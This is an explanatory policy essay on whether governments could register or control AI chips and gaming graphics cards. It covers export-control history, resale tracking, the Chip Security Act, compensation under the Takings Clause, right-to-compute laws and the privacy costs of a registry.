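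Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000. The following month, press reports said that the trade ministry had put the console and its memory card under export controls because the console's graphics processing might be good enough to help guide a missile. Exports worth more than 50,000 yen needed permission. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad without permission, but not two. Sony still launched it in the United States and Europe that autumn.

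Fears about military use of consoles were exaggerated in 2000 but not absurd. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s because they provided cheap computing power. The same year, Sony released an update that removed the option to install Linux, which such projects relied on. American owners sued, and Sony eventually agreed to pay $3.75 million. A government that wanted manufacturers to disable AI functions on cards already sold could expect similar lawsuits, unless it changed the law first.

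These limits applied to exports, so an American could keep any number of Power Macs at home. A bigger difference from a compute cap is that officials could raise the export limits without defeating their purpose, which was to keep a lead over other countries. That lead could survive if everyone's computers improved. A compute cap is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, so it would fail if governments raised it whenever shops began selling faster cards.

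### Are AI chips like controlled medicines?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares Plan A's rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on chip regulation, Alexander points out that the factories that make these medicines must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies that buy them must do the same and protect their stock from theft. They also record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors in the state can search.

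These rules have not made Xanax expensive (a month's supply costs about $14), and they don't seem to have stopped companies from developing new versions of such drugs. But they cause a lot of irritation through extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. Alexander argues that regulating chip factories should be easier, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. According to the essay, Plan A would probably move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. Alexander's own estimate was milder, from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert Alexander consulted estimated from the 20th to the 95th.

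Alexander also considers whether enforcement could do more harm than the rules themselves, as happened when the ban on cocaine led to police raids on homes and the growth of drug cartels. Alexander thinks this is unlikely with chips and notes that the US export rules of January 2026 already make chip companies check their customers' identities, with hardly any public protest.

The comparison is convincing for factories and data centres, the businesses that Plan A would regulate. It is much less reassuring for gamers if a government extends the rules to their cards. They would then be like patients in the medicine system, who need a doctor's approval and appear in the database. Alexander's own account of missed prescriptions suggests the burden on patients is considerable.

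A reader of Astral Codex Ten objects to comparing AI chips with goods that have a clearly separate industrial form. Enriching uranium, for example, takes industrial equipment that looks nothing like a household product. The reader argues that AI chips are "omni-use" because they are only somewhat optimised versions of things that billions of people already own and want to keep.

Another reader replies that governments can restrict the optimised version and leave the ordinary one alone. The line between them can be arbitrary. American food inspectors, for example, accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, and enforcing that limit doesn't require a surveillance state.

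A third reader points out that nobody will pay extra for apple butter with more hair in it. But chip buyers will pay extra for speed, so manufacturers have a strong reason to design the fastest chip the rule allows. AI developers would then buy that chip, and regulators would have to extend the rule, perhaps until it covered almost every computer.

Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the export limits, which supports the first half of that prediction. The second half is less certain. The US government responded to the A800 by changing what it measured, and it kept an exemption for slower gaming cards. A limit with a wide safety margin would also reduce the gain from designing a chip just below it, but that margin would shrink as gaming cards and algorithms improved.

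### How graphics cards compare

In the schemes that worked best, a few companies controlled the supply, or ordinary buyers needed so little that a large order stood out. It also helped if people used the product up, and if those who could not get it had something else to buy. The table compares gaming cards with three of the other goods on these points and on how quickly the product improves.

| | Cold tablets | Explosives chemicals | Small drones | Gaming cards |
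|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few makers | Yes, for the key ingredient | No | Fairly few | Yes |
| Small normal purchases | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes for gamers, no for businesses |
| Used up | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Substitutes | One that does not work | Often a weaker solution | Drones under 250 grams | Slower cards and consoles |
| Improves every generation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Gaming cards do best on the criterion of **few makers**. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design practically all of them, and TSMC makes nearly all the current chips. A government could get a complete count of new cards from a handful of companies. The cards become harder to track after they leave those companies, because they pass through distributors and thousands of shops, and then through private sales that no company records.

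Households also rarely buy more than one or two cards at a time, so an order for forty is easy to notice. Wholesalers could report such orders to the authorities, as chemical sellers report suspicious ones, without anyone asking gamers for identification. The reports would also include orders from internet cafés and render farms, so officials would need to check that the cards had gone where the buyer said. Someone could still avoid a report by recruiting individual buyers, but would have to trust dozens of people to keep quiet.

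The main weakness of controlling purchases of graphics cards is that the cards last for years. A monthly limit on tablets works partly because people use them up, so a patient who bought some last year probably has few left. Graphics cards accumulate, and two people in a household who each bought one a year could own twelve after six years without breaking a purchase limit. The RTX 3060, which went on sale in 2021, was still the second most common card among Steam users in November 2026. A licence for new purchases would therefore leave most existing cards outside the system for years, and owners could sell them to people who had no licence.

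Resale would be particularly hard to control. Pharmacies cannot legally buy back leftover Xanax, so there is no lawful second-hand market to monitor. But gamers routinely sell an old card to pay for a new one. If each sale needed permission, as Plan A would require for AI chips, officials would have to process a huge number of small private transactions. If resale stayed unrestricted, a buyer could collect cards from strangers one at a time.

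**Constant improvement** in graphics cards makes any fixed speed limit outdated. A pseudoephedrine tablet is no stronger than in 2006, so the 9-gram limit still means the same thing. A licence requirement for cards faster than the RTX 5090 would affect very few people today. But at the recent growth rate of 28 percent a year, the successors to cards half that fast would reach the limit in less than three years, and ordinary gamers would begin to need licences.

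## Registering accelerators already in private hands

A licence for new purchases leaves out the chips that people already own. To cover those, a government would need a register linking each chip to an owner and an address, and would have to keep it correct for as long as the chip worked. The MIRI agreement would register large clusters, and Plan A would register the businesses that make, buy and host AI chips. Neither plan would track a chip from one private owner to the next, but combining their rules gives a fair idea of what that would involve.

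### From the first sale to the scrapyard

Suppose an animation studio buys one H100, uses it for three years and sells it to a freelance programmer, who has it repaired once and eventually scraps it.

| Step | Who has to act | What is lost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | The distributor reports the serial number and the buyer | The chip never enters the register |
| Buyer check | The distributor confirms who the buyer is | The entry has a false name, and one buyer can pose as many |
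| Entry in the register | The studio reports where it keeps the chip | Officials can't tell which chips are in the same place |
| Resale | The studio reports the new owner | Officials look for the chip at the wrong address |
| Repair | The workshop reports any new serial number | One chip has two entries, or none |
| Disposal | A recycler certifies that it has destroyed the chip | A chip listed as scrap may still be working |

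Distributors are the easiest to supervise because there are few of them and the US export rule of January 2026 already requires buyer checks for some sales to China. Officials could also compare the register with the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, which would show how many chips were unregistered but not who had them.

Resale is much harder to supervise, because a buyer and seller who want to avoid Plan A's permit or the MIRI agreement's 14 days' notice can simply say nothing. If owners report a share p of their resales and nobody corrects an entry later, the share of entries that still name the right owner after n resales is

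pⁿ.

If owners report 90 percent of resales, 73 percent of registry entries are still correct after three resales. The figure falls below 3 percent if they report only 30 percent, which is the share of crypto miners that Russia had registered by mid-2025.

Repairs can also make the register inaccurate, because manufacturers often replace a faulty card instead of mending it, which gives the owner a new serial number. Workshops can also move a chip to another circuit board, as some in China did with RTX 4090s. The register therefore has to identify the chip itself rather than rely on the label on the card. This is feasible for an H100, which has a factory-installed secret key that it can use to prove its identity to another computer.

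When a chip breaks permanently, its owner has little reason to report it, so the register gradually accumulates entries for chips that no longer work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken AI chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. This would give owners a reason to hand the chips in and prevent anyone from repairing them for use in an unmonitored cluster.

### How many people would have to register

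Nobody publishes the number of people and organisations that own AI chips, so the estimates here are rough. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and five firms owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. That leaves about 5.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. If the other cluster owners had 1,000 each on average, there would be about 6,000 such owners, or about 60,000 if the average were 100.

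A register of every chip as fast as an H100 would also cover the owners of smaller groups of chips. If these owners have between 1 and 5 percent of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents, in groups that average four, the register would add roughly 15,000 to 70,000 owners.

The Steam survey is a better starting point for gaming cards. Valve reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. If the survey's September 2026 shares applied to all of them, about 500,000 would have an RTX 5090 and 860,000 an RTX 4090. The true numbers are probably higher, because Steam has grown since 2021 and some people buy these cards for work.

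| What the register covers | Owners worldwide, rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 6,000–60,000 |
| Every chip of at least one H100-equivalent | 20,000–130,000 |
| Also gaming cards above 4,800 TPP | At least 1.4 million |
| Also the RTX 5070 and everything faster | More than 6 million |

Nearly all the owners in the top two rows are organisations, which have staff to handle the paperwork. Extending the register from clusters to single chips would therefore burden few households, and it would let officials notice when someone was assembling a cluster one chip at a time. The exact wording would matter, though. Scher and colleagues want governments to watch sales "in excess of 1 H100-equivalent", which would exclude the sale of a single H100, or of a single H200, which has the same arithmetic speed.

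No gaming card has reached one H100-equivalent yet. At the recent growth rate of 28 percent a year, the top gaming card would do so in about mid-2028, and a register meant for AI chips would then begin to include increasing numbers of gamers.

A register that included gaming cards from the start would cover at least ten times as many owners as one limited to AI chips, and far more resales. If one owner in five sold a card each year, officials would have to process about 270,000 transfers annually for the RTX 4090 and 5090, or more than 1.2 million if the register covered the RTX 5070 and above.

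### Finding chips that nobody registers

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

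The estimate is a share of chips rather than of owners, so governments could reach 98.5 percent and still overlook most of the small laboratories. At the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5 percent would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 19,000 groups of sixteen.

Scher and colleagues describe eleven ways to find chips, including mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews with technicians and rewards for owners who come forward, and rate how useful each would be for clusters of different sizes. In a domestic search, sales records would be very useful for finding clusters as small as 1,000 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16. They don't rate any method for finding a single chip, because they don't intend to register single chips. Records can also be wrong about where a chip is. They estimate that smugglers have probably already taken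 between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Almost none of this would work for a second-hand gaming card. Shops may not record which customer bought which serial number, and even a complete record is out of date after one private sale. The card runs from an ordinary wall socket and its owner installs it without help, so there is no unusual electricity bill to investigate and no technician to interview. Inspectors can recognise a data centre on sight, but to find a graphics card they would have to enter someone's home and open the computer.

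Updates to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, might help a little. Scher and colleagues suggest updates that make chips report their location, bundled with security fixes to give owners a reason to install them. They consider this most useful against private owners, but admit that people could refuse the update. Gamers would probably install it, since new games often need new drivers, but someone hiding forty cards would not.

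Missing these cards would also leave little computing power unregistered, even though there are many of them. The 1.4 million RTX 4090s and 5090s in the Steam estimate have a combined speed of about 500,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. That is at most 1 percent of the 50 to 66 million H100-equivalents of AI chips that companies will have sold by the end of 2026, and Plan A already allows for missing 1.5 percent.

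### The Chip Security Act

The closest American law has come to a chip register is the Chip Security Act, an export bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether advanced chips sold abroad have ended up in the wrong country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined the chips by export-control categories that include the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

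That June, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) does not direct the department to require checks on chips "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". That wording covers the RTX 5090, however high its TPP. The amendment also excludes all chips inside the United States and does not call for kill switches or physical changes to hardware. These clauses limit only what the new law would order the department to do, so officials could still try to use its existing export powers on gaming cards sold abroad.

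The amendment would also cover second-hand sales of data-centre chips abroad. A Malaysian company could sell an H100 within Malaysia only if the chip had an approved checking method, but an American could sell one within the United States without any check. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, though this would not include chips in American homes. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

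Companies could meet the requirement through inspections, signed statements that all their chips are accounted for, or location checks over the internet. In a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds can be no farther away than

200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

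A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of it. That is precise enough to show that a chip in Frankfurt hasn't been moved to Beijing, but not to show whether sixteen chips are in one garage or in sixteen houses, which is what a limit on private clusters depends on.

Industry's public and private statements have differed on whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies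 outside the United States to use its tracking software.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other measures to the defence bill. The last senator whose approval the measures needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text, so the exemption for gaming cards could still change.

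The other two measures also leave American owners alone. One covers chip-making equipment, and the other, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A June proposal for similar export licences, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), sets limits of 4,800 TPP and 1,400 GB/s of memory speed. The RTX 5090 exceeds both, but is exempt because Nvidia doesn't sell it for data centres. The proposal's only domestic duties would apply to an American company that wanted to send chips to its own sites in most countries without a licence. The company would have to meet security standards, accept yearly audits or certify its compliance, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The scheme is voluntary, and owners of gaming PCs would have no reason to join.

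### Paying owners for their chips

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Scher and colleagues mention it as a possible legal route for moving chips into monitored data centres. How much an owner could claim would depend on what the government did with the chip.

Owners would probably receive no compensation for registration alone, since they would keep the chip and could still use it. If the government took the chip for its own use, it would normally owe the owner the market price. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that this protection covers movable goods as well as land. Payment would be based on the chip's value when it was taken, so someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $1,999 could receive $5,090. At that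 price, the 500,000 cards in the Steam estimate would cost about $2.5 billion if every government followed the American rule.

Owners would be less certain to receive compensation under a ban on keeping chips at home. In 2019 a federal rule required owners of bump stocks, which let a rifle fire much faster, to destroy them or hand them in without compensation. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claims for compensation in 2021, because the law already banned machine guns and let the agency that issued the rule decide what counted as one. The Supreme Court later struck down the rule for a different reason. Owners of graphics cards would have a stronger case, since no existing law treats the cards as contraband.

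The government might also let people keep their cards but forbid them to sell them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling old objects made with eagle feathers, without requiring compensation for the owners, who could still keep the objects or give them away. By the same reasoning, gamers might not be entitled to compensation for a resale ban, even if it cost them thousands of dollars each.

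The MIRI agreement would fall between these cases. A laboratory with twenty H100s would still own them, but might have to put them in someone else's building and use them remotely. The laboratory could argue that the government had taken physical possession of the chips, and the government would answer that it had only regulated their location. No American court has decided a case like this about computers, and the outcome might depend on how well the remote access worked.

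### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in April 2025, requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The law's definition of computing resources includes hardware, so it covers a graphics card as well as a data centre. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar measures.

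The wording resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. If Montana itself tried to ban private ownership of the RTX 5090, it would have to show that the danger was serious and that no milder rule would work. That would be difficult because the card has less than half the TPP of one H100. A limit on large clusters would be easier to defend. A registration requirement alone might pass easily, because a court could decide that having to report a card doesn't restrict ownership.

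These laws bind state and local governments. They can't block a valid federal law or treaty, because the Constitution ranks both above state law. They also protect only lawful uses, so they wouldn't help someone whose unregistered chip was illegal under federal law.

A state could still make a federal register harder to run. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs carry out background checks on handgun buyers. Montana's police could likewise refuse to check graphics cards, leaving federal officials to do the work. Their refusal would matter much more if the register covered millions of PCs than if it covered only a few thousand data centres.

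If Congress meant to include those PCs, it would also have to say so clearly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the law implementing the chemical weapons treaty against a woman who put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The Supreme Court refused to apply the law to such a local crime without a clear sign that Congress had intended it. A law implementing a compute treaty could meet the same objection if it listed "GPUs" and officials used it against the owner of a gaming PC.

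### Could a register stay out of people's homes?

David Schneider-Joseph, who played a leading part in advising the US government on AI chip export controls, thinks strict controls on computing power would intrude on everyone. He contrasts AI chips with uranium. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station and make sure it produces only electricity, without checking what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so knowing where a chip is reveals very little about whether its owner is using it dangerously.

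Schneider-Joseph spent months looking for a technique that could detect or block only the dangerous uses and leave nearly all others private, and concluded that probably none exists. He accepts some export controls and buyer checks, but warns that whoever ran a stricter system would gain enough power to help create a permanent authoritarian state.

Astral Codex Ten responds to such objections by saying that Plan A's rules for factories, data centres and corporate buyers would not reach people's homes. This is a good answer as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips. If a gaming PC is too weak for harmful uses, a government doesn't have to identify the harmless ones, and a register of large clusters can leave the PC out.

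Registration would be less effective over several decades. Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A accepts that better chips and algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. Anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and neither country could trust the other's register. Preventing this completely might take measures that seem authoritarian, so Plan A aims to finish its alignment work before then. If that work took too long, governments would have to extend the register to much smaller owners, with the intrusion that Schneider-Joseph expects, or accept that it no longer covered all the dangerous hardware.
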